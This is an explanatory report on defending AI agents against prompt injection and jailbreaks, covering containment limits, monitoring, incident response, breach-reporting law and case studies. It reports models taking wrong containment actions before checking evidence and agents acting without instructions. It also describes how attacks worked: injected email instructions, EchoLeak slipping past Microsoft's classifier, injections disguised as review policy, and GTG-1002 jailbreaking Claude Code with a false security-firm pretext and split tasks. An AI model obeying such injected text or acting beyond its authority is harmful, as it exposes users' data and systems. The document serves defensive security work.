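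A sandbox doesn't prevent misuse of tools that the agent needs for its job. The mail assistant, for example, could still leak a contract by sending an email. The restrictions mainly burden developers, whose agents may be unable to install software or open files that a task turns out to need.

An allowlist for outbound traffic blocks connections to any destination the company hasn't approved. According to McKerchar, a comprehensive one can stop an agent from communicating with outsiders at all, so an injection has no way to get data out. But an agent that does research or tries new services can't do its job with a short list, and maintaining lists for many agents takes a lot of effort.

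Partial blocking may only slow an attacker down. When direct outbound connections failed, the intruders at the internet provider set up a relay inside the network. They sent the data out through webhook and notification services, which applications normally use to send each other automatic messages. A company therefore has to consider what each approved destination could pass on, and apply the same restrictions to the other machines the agent can reach.

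### Caps, delays and backups

A rate cap reduces *r* in the timing model, while a quota or spending limit sets *C*. A $50 limit on each refund does not limit the total loss if the agent can issue any number of refunds. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare investigated the misuse of a token with no rate limit. The attackers made about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any succeeded. A cap of ten requests an hour would have blocked about 390 of them, but a single successful request could still have copied all the data.

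A company also needs an overall cap, because the caps on individual agents add up. If one hostile email hijacks 50 agents and each can send 20 records, 1,000 records can leak. If the 20-record cap renews daily, an attacker can take 600 records a month through a single agent. But a product recall might require thousands of legitimate messages in one afternoon, so someone must be available to raise the cap.

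Delays suit actions that can wait, such as a supplier payment or a bulk mailing, but not sending a login code that expires in two minutes. A delay prevents harm only if something triggers a review before it ends.

A company can repair harm more easily if the agent's actions are reversible. For example, an agent might move files to a recycle bin that it can't empty. In the Azure attack, the attacker made more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, mostly within about seven minutes. Microsoft found that resource locks and deletion protection blocked some of these attempts, but the attacker still deleted most of the targeted accounts. Attempts to delete databases failed only because the attacker used an unsupported version of the interface.

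The intruder also tried to interfere with the victim's recovery protections. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend keeping backups that nobody can alter in storage that the agent's credentials can't access. These backups cost money, can conflict with a duty to erase personal data, and don't protect against disclosure of data.

### Asking a person

Human approval can prevent harm altogether if the harness waits for an answer and the person notices the problem, but reviewers have limited attention. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, checking them all would take more than eight hours. If only 20 need approval, the work takes ten minutes, and the reviewer has a better chance of reading each request properly. When requests become routine, reviewers may approve dangerous ones, as the coding testers did with most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

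McKerchar recommends approving safe, frequent actions automatically and having people review only rare, irreversible ones. Rittenhouse and Johnson would send every high-impact action to a person, even when the software is confident that the action is safe. Their approach makes sense after an injection, because the attacker's text may have influenced the confidence score too.

The agent must not be able to fake or reuse an approval. McKerchar proposes using a passkey to tie each approval to a specific request, which the user might confirm by touching a fingerprint reader. He would also require approval whenever an agent seeks new tools, credentials or network destinations. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the agent for a minute could permanently expand what it can do. These approvals delay actions by seconds or minutes and changes to the agent's permissions by hours, and someone has to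 be available to respond to the requests.

### Keeping hostile text from choosing the action

Many of these limits depend on a clear separation between what the model proposes and what the surrounding software carries out. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness in which the model proposes an action and the host, the application that contains the agent, decides whether to authorise it under an explicit policy. The same system covers tools, plugins, memory and subordinate agents, so add-ons shouldn't escape its rules. The host also records each decision, and investigators can replay the session later.

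The researchers claim no formal guarantee of safety. In Agentao, a hostile email can still cause the model to propose a harmful action, and the host may authorise it if the policy is too permissive. Rittenhouse and Johnson therefore consider the most important measure to be denying every tool call that no rule permits, as Progent does. This blocks tools that nobody considered, but it also blocks legitimate work until somebody writes the missing rule. McKerchar suggests running the rules in log-only mode at first to see what they would block.

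Other designs try to prevent hostile text from influencing the choice of action at all. The simplest restricts the model to a fixed menu of actions and never shows it their results. A customer could ask such an agent to reset a password or track a parcel, but not to explain an unusual bill.

Willison's Dual LLM pattern is more flexible because it divides the work between two models. One can use tools but never reads untrusted content, which goes to a second model that has no tools. Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from a supplier. The model with tools plans the steps from her request alone. The second model extracts the amount and account number from the invoice, and ordinary software passes those values to the payment tool without showing them to the planning model. An instruction in the invoice to forward the company's contracts can't add a step to the plan.

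The invoice could still contain a false account number. CaMeL (2025), from Google DeepMind, adds a check on what the plan does with its data. In McKerchar's summary, the model proposes actions, and a separate policy engine that always applies its rules the same way decides whether to execute them. A suitable rule for the invoice would allow payment only to an account in the company's supplier records.

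These designs are less useful when the right actions depend on untrusted text. If an employee asks her assistant to do whatever a colleague asks for in an email, the assistant can't plan the task before reading the email. The designs also rely on the user being honest, because the plan comes from the user's request, and a jailbreaker writes that request. McKerchar considers CaMeL a particularly strong design but found no version ready for production. He also points to a 2025 paper by researchers at IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft that describes six patterns for limiting a model with process boundaries and policy engines. A company can choose a different pattern for each task instead of securing one agent that does everything.

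Meta's Agents Rule of Two is easier to apply because it requires no new architecture. It limits an agent to two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems, and changing anything outside itself. The third is broader than the ability to communicate in Willison's lethal trifecta because it also covers actions such as deleting records, which can cause harm without sending anything.

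The mail assistant breaks the rule. To comply, the company could let it read everything but send nothing, let it send messages but read only trusted internal mail, or let it answer strangers without access to the archive. Each option removes something employees want. An agent that follows the rule can still do harm. For example, an assistant with no access to sensitive systems could obey a stranger's email and send customers false payment details. After a jailbreak, the danger comes from the user's request, so an agent open to the public should treat its users' messages as untrusted input.

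### Better detection or tighter limits

McKerchar wants companies to assume that attackers will control the model and to concentrate on limiting what it can then do. Rittenhouse and Johnson similarly write, "The model is never the control." Restrictions work from the first day, even against attacks that nobody has seen before. By contrast, Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning detection rules, and the agent is running during that time.

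The best argument for relying on detection is that a permission allows bad uses of a tool along with good ones. Restricting who the mail assistant can write to, for example, wouldn't stop it from telling one regular supplier another's prices. Tight restrictions can also defeat the purpose of having an agent. McKerchar himself says that pilot projects have failed because companies constrained their agents so much that the agents became ineffective.

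Automated attackers also produce many signs that defenders can detect. Microsoft describes bursts of varied requests and rapid retries as signs of ARTEX, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that tools like it "trade stealth for speed". In the Azure attack, one identity spent about 15.5 hours mapping the victim's systems. If most of the mapping came before the seven minutes of deletions, as seems likely, an alert during it could have prevented most of the damage.

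Supporters of restriction can reply that attacks may become less noisy. The National Cyber Security Centre warns that future tools may put more emphasis on stealth, and a hijacked assistant that sends one contract makes much less noise than an intruder mapping a network. Supporters of detection can answer that a blocking monitor, when it works, acts before the harm occurs and so has an exposure window close to zero, and that restrictions also fail, as AgentCore's default permissions did.

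The timing model helps to weigh these arguments. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of hijackings of the customer-service agent and stops each after 15 minutes, but never notices the rest. Without a quota, a hijacking that the monitor catches leaks 450 records, and one that it misses eventually leaks all 10,000. The average is:

`0.95 × 450 + 0.05 × 10,000 ≈ 928 records per hijacking`

More than half of the expected loss comes from the 5% of hijackings that the monitor misses. Halving the response time would reduce the average loss to about 714 records, and halving the miss rate would reduce it to about 689. A quota of 20 messages that only a person can renew would reduce it to 20 without any improvement to the monitor.

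But if the agent needs to send 500 legitimate messages a day, a quota of 20 would block most of its work. The choice between restrictions and detection depends largely on how closely legitimate work resembles misuse. Restrictions are the better main defence for actions that are rarely necessary and hard to reverse, such as exporting a whole database. For actions that the agent performs all day, the company has to rely more on detection and keeping the harm from each action small. McKerchar wants both for network traffic, because restriction alone misses unexpected routes and monitoring alone detects the problem too late.

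### When layers fail together

A company that multiplies the failure rates of its defences may underestimate how many attacks will get through. If a monitor misses 5% of attacks, a network allowlist fails to stop 10%, and a human approver wrongly accepts 20%, multiplying gives 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or one attack in 1,000.

As with two monitors, that figure holds only if the failures are independent. For any two layers, the correct formula is:

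`P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed)`

Suppose all three defences take their settings from the same administrator account, and 2% of attacks gain control of it and switch all three off. If the defences still fail independently in the other 98% of attacks, the overall failure rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the original estimate. Improving the monitor would barely change this rate, while separating the administrator accounts would reduce it far more.

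A backup gives no independent protection if the credential that deletes the data can also delete the backup. Layers that use separate accounts can still share a weakness. For example, the false claim that two suppliers had agreed to share prices might deceive both the judge and the employee who approves the reply.

To find shared weaknesses, a company can trace each defence's permissions, as it does each agent's, and look for accounts, software and information that several defences depend on. It can also disable one layer in a test environment and see whether the others still stop an attack. If switching off the monitor also stops approval requests from appearing, the approval step depends on the monitor and isn't a separate layer.

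## What do responders do after an alert?

Suppose a monitor reports that the mail assistant has just sent three files to an address nobody at the company recognises. Responders can act at once, before they know whether an employee, a stranger or the assistant itself is responsible, because the first steps are the same in all three cases.

### Triage and the first stop

Triage means deciding whether an alert is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. The quickest check is the mail server's log, which shows whether the messages left, who received them and whether the assistant is still sending. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that responders also estimate which people and data the incident affects and whether any regulator will need to know.

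In an ordinary intrusion, a responder would phone the employee early on. In this case she could be the attacker, so it makes sense to stop the assistant from sending mail before calling her. If the alert turns out to be false, suspending that one permission will have caused her little inconvenience.

Responders to ordinary intrusions often have reason to wait. Security Magazine summarises a 2020 advisory in which government agencies warned against acting too early, since an intruder who notices may change tactics, and said that resetting passwords in advance may not help because the intruder probably has several. This advice assumes the intruder has other ways in. An attacker who has only planted text in an email does not, and the assistant can send another file every few seconds, so waiting usually does more harm than good. The older advice becomes relevant again if the stolen files contain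 passwords, because the attacker may then have independent access.

### Cutting off valid credentials

If responders only end the agent's session, the harness can start another one with the same token. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, a page of advice for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, lists ending only the session as a common mistake.

AWS recommends automating the response in three steps. The software first copies the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations. It then attaches a "deny-all" policy to the agent's role (the identity that carries its permissions). This blocks the agent's requests but keeps the role for investigators to examine. Finally, the software alerts other automated processes that depend on the agent so they can switch to a fallback.

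Copying the agent's state before stopping it protects evidence but leaves the agent running during the copy. If the copy takes two minutes and the agent emails a file every five seconds, it could send another 24 files. A harness that can freeze the agent before copying its state avoids this problem. Otherwise, the company can block outgoing mail first, since that erases nothing from the agent's memory.

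A deny-all policy on AWS does not affect a token that another company's mail server issued, so responders must revoke the token on that server. Resetting the employee's password is the usual response to a hijacked account, but it may leave the token valid, and the attacker may never have known the password.

The responders then have to replace every credential that the assistant could have exposed, including any passwords in the three files. Some of these credentials will belong to other people. Lebanon24 reports that OpenCode, which hosts a service for coding agents, told some users it had exposed their access keys for AI providers such as Anthropic and Google. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider that issued a key can cancel it, and the account holder who must request this may not know about the leak.

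### Saving the evidence

Investigators need more than the list of messages sent. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* recommends saving six things:

- the prompt and everything else the model received
- the tools the agent had
- a log of its actions and decisions
- a record of who gave it authority
- its outputs and where they went
- its settings at the time

Responders save evidence, including the exact text of every message the mail assistant opened, because the sender might later delete or change a linked document. NIST, NSA and CISA also want organisations to keep rejected tool calls, according to The National Law Review. If the assistant tried four other addresses before one worked, responders can use the rejected calls to identify and investigate those four as well.

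In an ordinary intrusion, investigators can often rerun a malicious program and see it do the same thing. But even an exact copy of an AI assistant may respond differently to identical input, and might refuse a hostile instruction that the original followed, so CoSAI advises keeping the model's raw output.

If investigators ask the assistant why it sent the files, its answer is only a lead, because the model bases that answer on whatever it can read at the time, which may still include the attacker's email. The agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that investigators cross-check them with models from a different family. Those models will read the same hostile email, so CoSAI suggests running such tools in isolation.

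Companies also have to keep the evidence long enough. The TechRadar article warns that the usual 90-day retention period may end before a company learns that someone else's agent attacked it, since some laboratories have taken about that long to notify victims. But storing every prompt means storing a lot of personal information, so The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile this with their privacy duties before an incident.

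### Telling the three causes apart

Investigators can start with the first tool call that doesn't fit the employee's request, then read everything that reached the model before it. Suppose the employee asked for a summary of the week's mail, and the assistant opened a stranger's message and then searched for contracts. If that message contains an instruction to send contracts to an unknown address, the cause is almost certainly a prompt injection.

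| Cause | Typical evidence | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The employee's own messages ask for the transfer, perhaps under a false pretext | Suspend her access and check whether other users have tried the same method |
| Prompt injection | An email, document, tool description or saved note asks for it | Remove the text and find every agent that read it |
| Uninstructed action | Nothing the model received asks for it | Pause agents with the same model and settings, then change their permissions or instructions |

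If responders misdiagnose the cause, their remedy leaves the danger in place. Suspending the employee won't remove copies of a hostile email from 200 other mailboxes, and deleting a harmless email won't stop an overeager assistant from doing the same thing again.

Some cases are harder to classify. An outsider who has stolen the employee's password can type requests that look like hers, so investigators should check the location and method of the sign-in. She might also have pasted text from a website without noticing that it contained an instruction, in which case a stranger wrote the instruction even though it appears in her message.

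It is hardest to establish that the assistant acted without instructions, because investigators have to rule out the other causes first. If the assistant saved a hostile instruction in its notes three weeks earlier and the company kept records of only the latest session, an injection would look like the assistant's own mistake. Investigators should therefore record the cause as unknown until they have checked the assistant's memory and earlier sessions.

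Responders can test a suspicious email by rerunning the task with simulated mail tools, with and without the email. They need to repeat the test because if the email causes a leak in 30% of runs, a single rerun will show no leak 70% of the time, and responders could wrongly clear the email. The chance that ten independent reruns all show no leak is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The test also requires the same model version and settings, which a vendor may have changed since the incident.

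### Finding and removing the hostile text

If the cause was an injection, the responders next look for other sessions that read the same content. An attacker can reword an instruction for each recipient, so it helps to search by sender, link and destination address as well as by wording. An outgoing message to the same unknown address could reveal a second hijacked assistant even if the email that hijacked it looked different.

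The assistant may also have spread the instruction, for example by including it in a summary it saved to a shared document. The responders keep an isolated copy for the investigation and remove the text from mailboxes, documents and saved memory. CoSAI recommends resetting the memory of an affected system and rebuilding any search index that includes poisoned data. A full reset also deletes useful notes, so a company with good backups might instead restore a version of the memory saved before the first hostile message arrived.

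Next, the responders use the mail server's records to reverse what they can. The TechRadar article advises looking for anything that would outlast the session, such as new application permissions, automatic connections to other services, code changes, and notes for other agents. For the mail assistant, the most dangerous leftover might be a rule that forwards all future mail to the attacker, which would keep working after the company revoked the token.

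The responders can't undo the disclosure of the three files, but they can ask the recipient's mail provider to suspend the account.

### Testing before restart

To test its repairs, the company can feed the recorded tool calls to the improved monitor without running the model, which gives the same result each time if the monitor uses fixed rules. The agencies recommend this replay to confirm that the stronger controls would have caught the incident. The company can also run the assistant many times against the hostile email and reworded versions of it, to see whether a slightly different attack would work.

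According to The National Law Review, the agencies also recommend rebuilding from versions known to be clean, and checking that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism work before restarting the agent. Someone should then document the decision to restart and the remaining risk. AWS adds that more than one person should have to approve the restart. CoSAI prefers a gradual return with extra monitoring, so the mail assistant might regain the ability to search before the ability to send.

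The responders also notify the people affected, including those whose information was in the files and anyone else who received the email. If the attacker sent it from a supplier's hijacked account, the supplier needs to know too. The warning should describe the hostile email without quoting it, because a quoted instruction could hijack the recipient's assistant.

### Where the guidance agrees, and what supports it

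| Guidance | Intended readers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-61r3 | Any organisation | Makes incident response part of everyday risk management |
| NIST, NSA and CISA key practices | Mainly organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover, report |
| CoSAI framework | Companies that build or use AI systems | Different containment steps for different kinds of AI system |
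| AWS | Companies that run agents on its cloud | An automatic isolation sequence |

NIST (2025) finalised the general guidance in April 2025 and organised it around the six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. CoSAI and the three agencies build on it. All the guidance written for AI systems recommends preparing for incidents, preserving evidence, cutting off access and checking that the system is safe before restarting it.

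The main disagreement is over how much to automate. AWS considers it a mistake to wait for a person, because the agent could continue for hours. The agencies want the affected session shut down automatically and similar agents paused. CoSAI puts more weight on human review and the effect of containment on the business. It also recommends making copies before containment. This is sensible if the agent has already stopped, but risky if it is still sending files.

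There is little direct evidence that these steps work. AWS says its method isolates agents "within minutes" but gives no measurements. NIST's workshop report, quoted by MeriTalk, says traditional response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. There seems to be no published comparison of companies that follow such guidance with companies that don't. Some steps hardly need one, since an agent can't use a mail server that rejects its token. Evidence matters more for automatic isolation, because a mistake can shut down something useful.

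### When the responder is also a language model

*OpenSec* (2026) tests whether language models can make containment decisions themselves. In each simulated incident, an attacker sends a deceptive email, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches sensitive data and tries to take it. The responding model has 15 steps to read logs, emails and alerts. It can isolate a machine, block an internet domain or reset a user's account. Some of the evidence contains injected instructions intended to mislead it. A fixed program scores the model's actions against the right answers. Containment that the model only recommends in its report doesn't count.

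The paper's latest version covers four models with 40 episodes each. Its false-positive rate is the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment action. GPT-5.2 acted in every episode, on average at about step 4, and had a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about step 10.6, and its rate was 45%. A later publication by the same author, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (jbarnes850, 2026), reports results for eight models. The fourth column below is the third divided by the second.

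| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong action | Wrong action, when it acted | Wrong actions per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 72% | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 86% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 77% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60.0% | 62% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 70% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 0.45 |
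| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 98% | 0.79 |

Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi have the lowest false-positive rates partly because they often did nothing. GPT-5.2 Codex was less likely than either to make a mistake when it acted. GPT-5.2 took 0.45 wrong containment actions for each correct one, so about three in ten of its actions were mistakes, and the false-positive rates shouldn't be read as showing that most actions were wrong. All the models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often shut down something harmless as well.

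The models also tended to act before checking. Only 37.5% of GPT-5.2's containment actions came after it retrieved trusted evidence about the target. It repeatedly blocked harmless billing and personnel sites, which jbarnes850 attributes to habits from training. Checking first didn't guarantee restraint, though. Sonnet 4.6 had the best score for gathering evidence, at 72.2%, but still took a wrong action in 92.5% of episodes.

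An attacker who can't break into a company might persuade its automated responder to disconnect the company's own systems. Crude injected commands misled the models in at most 7.5% of episodes, but instructions disguised as ordinary security notices misled them in 15% to 45%.

These results are a good reason not to give such models unlimited authority, but they don't show how often a responder would cause trouble in practice. Every episode contains a real attack, so the test doesn't measure how models respond to false alarms. With 40 episodes, a measured rate of 45% is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 60%. According to the project's leaderboard, OpenSec (2026), the tests used default settings with short outputs, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 answered without separate reasoning first. The leaderboard also has no human comparison and doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

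How much harm delay causes is even less clear. Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the data-theft stage in all 15. But jbarnes850 describes the attacker as advancing regardless of what the defender does, so those episodes can't show how much harm earlier action would have prevented. The scoring also penalises wrong containment but not missed containment.

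### A wrong shutdown or a late one

A company can compare the two costs for each possible action. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *H* the extra harm from waiting for better evidence if it is, and *S* the cost of stopping something harmless. Acting now is better on average when:

`p × H > (1 − p) × S, which means p > S ÷ (S + H)`

Suppose waiting ten minutes would cause $4,900 of extra harm if the attack is real. If pausing one mail assistant costs $100, the company should pause it whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds 2%. If shutting down mail for the whole company costs $100,000, the company should wait until it is about 95% sure the attack is real.

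So automatic isolation makes most sense for small, reversible steps, such as holding one assistant's outgoing mail, which a language model could reasonably be allowed to do. Disconnecting a billing system should require stronger evidence and usually a person's approval, unless the possible harm is very large. The numbers will often be guesses, but even rough ones show why the same alert can justify an immediate pause but not a general shutdown.

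### Duties to report

No single law covers every agent incident. CoSAI lists several overlapping laws and advises companies to consult lawyers. The table gives the main deadlines for a company like the mail assistant's.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the data | A breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware, to the regulator |
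| EU cybersecurity law (NIS2) | Organisations in important sectors | A significant incident, including some that could cause severe harm but haven't yet | Early warning in 24 hours and a fuller notice in 72 |
| EU financial-resilience law (DORA) | Financial firms | A major technology incident | Four hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| US health-privacy law (HIPAA) | Healthcare organisations and insurers | A breach of unprotected health information | 60 days at most, to the people affected |
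| California's breach law | Businesses with data on California residents | Someone acquires certain unencrypted personal data without authorisation | 30 days, to the people affected |

Under the GDPR, the company must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. All 50 US states have breach laws, but their deadlines and the kinds of data they cover vary. A 2022 federal law, CIRCIA, will require critical-infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours once CISA's final rule takes effect.

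The EU AI Act applies mainly to companies that supply AI. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights. A separate rule gives providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, 15 days to report, or ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. An ordinary mail assistant wouldn't normally be high-risk.

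Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers of very large models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The company that uses the mail assistant has no duty under this law, though the developer of its model may.

If the company stops an incident before anyone is harmed, the incident usually triggers none of these duties. If the mail server held the three files and an administrator deleted them unread, no outsider acquired any personal data. The company should still check whether the assistant changed or deleted anything, or showed data to the wrong employee, because those can also be breaches under the GDPR. The GDPR also requires the company to record every breach internally, even one too minor to report.

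A company may have to report an incident even if nobody was hurt. Under NIS2, an incident can be significant because it was capable of causing severe disruption or considerable damage, so quick containment doesn't always remove the duty to report. SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A contract may require notice in other cases.

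Companies can also report near-misses voluntarily. The agencies ask for information about both near-misses and control incidents, including what the agent did without permission and why, not only which system it compromised. The TechRadar article argues that companies using agents should publish their near-misses, because a laboratory can see what its agent tried to do but not what happened to the company's systems.

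## Which incidents were stopped before users were harmed, and what stopped them?

The closest examples are four widely reported cases from 2025 and 2026, but none clearly shows a runtime monitor stopping a jailbroken agent before it did harm. Amazon shipped a coding assistant containing a destructive instruction, but an error in the attacker's code kept the instruction from reaching the model. Researchers found a serious flaw in Microsoft's Copilot before any known attacker did. An automated campaign against software projects did little damage at a company with narrow permissions, but a great deal at one whose stolen token had broad permissions. Anthropic banned an espionage group that had jailbroken its coding agent, but only after the group had broken into several organisations.

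### A destructive instruction in Amazon's coding assistant

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can add to their code editor as an extension. It has nearly one million installations, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. In July 2025, an attacker added code to the extension to try to make the assistant delete users' files and cloud resources.

The attacker got in through Amazon's build system. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), that system held a GitHub token with broader permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to change the extension's public source code, and Amazon's release process automatically included the change in the next version. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change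 to 13 July and the release to 17 July.

Outside researchers gave the first warning on 23 July, six days after the altered version became available to install. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released a clean version within about a day. Nothing in Amazon's description of the incident suggests that an internal control had detected the change earlier.

A syntax error, a mistake in how the attacker's code was written, protected users during those six days. According to the security company Tenable, the code started whenever the editor loaded the extension, but the error prevented it from calling the assistant. The assistant therefore never received the instruction. Nobody knows whether its model would have refused, or whether another control would have blocked the deletions.

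The error may have been deliberate. According to SC Media, the attacker told the news site 404 Media that the code was "designed to be defective" as a warning about Amazon's security. Whether or not that is true, the code failed because of the attacker's choice or mistake rather than Amazon's defences.

AWS based its statement that no customer lost anything on its own inspection of the code. Outsiders could check much of it, because the source was public and the altered version remained on users' computers until they updated. In its first statement, AWS mentioned only that someone had "attempted" an unapproved modification. It later acknowledged, in a bulletin updated on 25 July, that the malicious code went out with the extension.

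### A flaw in Copilot that researchers found first

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail and documents, so it is exposed in much the same way as the mail assistant. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the security company Aim Security found a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, that could have let an attacker extract sensitive data. The attack began with a single email and didn't require the user to click on anything. Microsoft already had a classifier to detect injected instructions, but Reddy and Gujral found in *EchoLeak* that the attack could get past it.

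Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which rated it critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, according to Information Security Buzz, before the details became public. Because Copilot runs on those servers, the fix protected every customer at once, whereas Amazon had to ask each user of its extension to install a new version.

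Microsoft says nobody exploited the flaw outside research. This is harder to verify than AWS's claim, because the relevant records are on Microsoft's servers and a victim would have seen no warning. Microsoft's statement is strong evidence only if an attack would have shown up in those records, and outsiders can't judge whether it would have.

EchoLeak is included here because no user is known to have been harmed, although it is strictly a vulnerability with no known attacker. The classifier Microsoft had deployed for exactly this kind of attack would not have stopped it.

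### One attacker, several targets

GitHub lets a software project run automated workflows whenever an outsider proposes a change or reports a problem. Some of these workflows call an AI agent to review the proposed change. In late February and early March 2026, an account named hackerbot-claw searched for badly configured workflows and attacked projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog, Aqua Security and others. The account described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, but nobody seems to have confirmed this. GitHub has since removed the account, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026).

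*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes attacks on seven targets. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells monitoring for these workflows. The article gives the number of compromised targets as four, five and six in different places, apparently because Sharma added evidence as the campaign went on and because one attack only partly worked.

The ambient-code project used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review proposals. An attacker submitted a proposal that replaced the project's standing instructions, which Claude read first, with instructions to alter the project and post a false approval. Claude recognised the prompt injection, refused to follow it and warned the maintainers. The attacker then tried a subtler version disguised as the project's own review policy, which Claude also refused, finishing in 89 seconds.

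The attack was possible because the project's settings let any GitHub user start the reviewer with permission to change code. A warning about this appeared in the log but didn't stop the run. A separate list limited the reviewer to four commands, for reading proposals and reports and for commenting. If the model had obeyed the attacker, this list would have kept it from altering the project, but probably wouldn't have prevented the false approval, because commenting was allowed.

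Pillar Security calls the refusal the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack in progress. But a refusal isn't containment, and the sample is small. A Datadog agent, also built on Claude, refused two more injections from the same attacker, but four refusals in four attempts are still consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 50% per attempt. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Datadog's account of the attack, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper don't rely on refusals. They quote Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 4.6.

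### A correct alert, 16 seconds late

Datadog's incident is the most informative in the campaign because the company was running a monitor and published exact times. The monitor uses a language model to check proposed code changes, including those from outsiders, for signs of malice, and sends suspicious ones to the security team.

On 27 February, hackerbot-claw submitted a malicious proposal to one of Datadog's projects. An automated workflow ran the attacker's command 17 seconds later, but the command failed. The monitor raised its alert 16 seconds after the workflow ran the command. Eighteen minutes after the first proposal, the attacker submitted a second, and this time the command worked.

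The monitor judged the first proposal correctly but could not stop either attempt, because it only sent alerts. If the workflow had waited about half a minute for the monitor's verdict, the command could have been blocked. Datadog handles nearly 10,000 proposals a week, so this short delay would also have affected many honest contributors. The company merged a fix about 11 hours after the first attempt.

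Datadog's permission settings limited the harm in the meantime. The workflow could write to the project, but company-wide rules prevented it from changing the main version of the code or the labels that mark releases. Workflows also couldn't propose or approve code changes, and this one had no access to important secrets. The attacker only added a harmless change to a separate copy of the code.

Datadog sells monitoring products, but its admission that the attack partly succeeded makes its account more believable. The workflow that ran the command was ordinary automation, not an AI agent, so the case is better evidence about permissions than about controlling a hijacked model. Hamsen and colleagues say the agent that refused the two injections had similar limits, and that even a successful injection could not have reached sensitive secrets or inserted code. Because the agent refused, the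 attack never tested those limits.

Aqua Security fared much worse. A workflow for Trivy, its free tool for finding security flaws in software, exposed a token with broad permissions. Sharma reports that an intruder used the token to make the project private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious version of Trivy's editor extension. According to Pillar Security, the extension started coding agents on users' computers with few restrictions and instructed them to collect passwords and keys.

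Aqua Security replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the attacker used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy itself. Somebody other than hackerbot-claw may have stolen the token first, because a timeline from Trivy's lead maintainer, which Robert reproduces on his blog, dates the first unauthorised use to about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw's proposal.

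At both companies, an outsider's code ran inside a workflow, and the damage depended on what that workflow's credentials allowed. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the attackers may have put more effort into Trivy.

### An espionage group that jailbroke Claude Code

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group that it believes works for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group jailbroke it by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attacks into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people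 chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

The pretext worked long enough for the group to launch the campaign, but the group's sustained activity led to its detection in mid-September 2025. At the campaign's peak, the group was making several requests a second. Over the next ten days after detection, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

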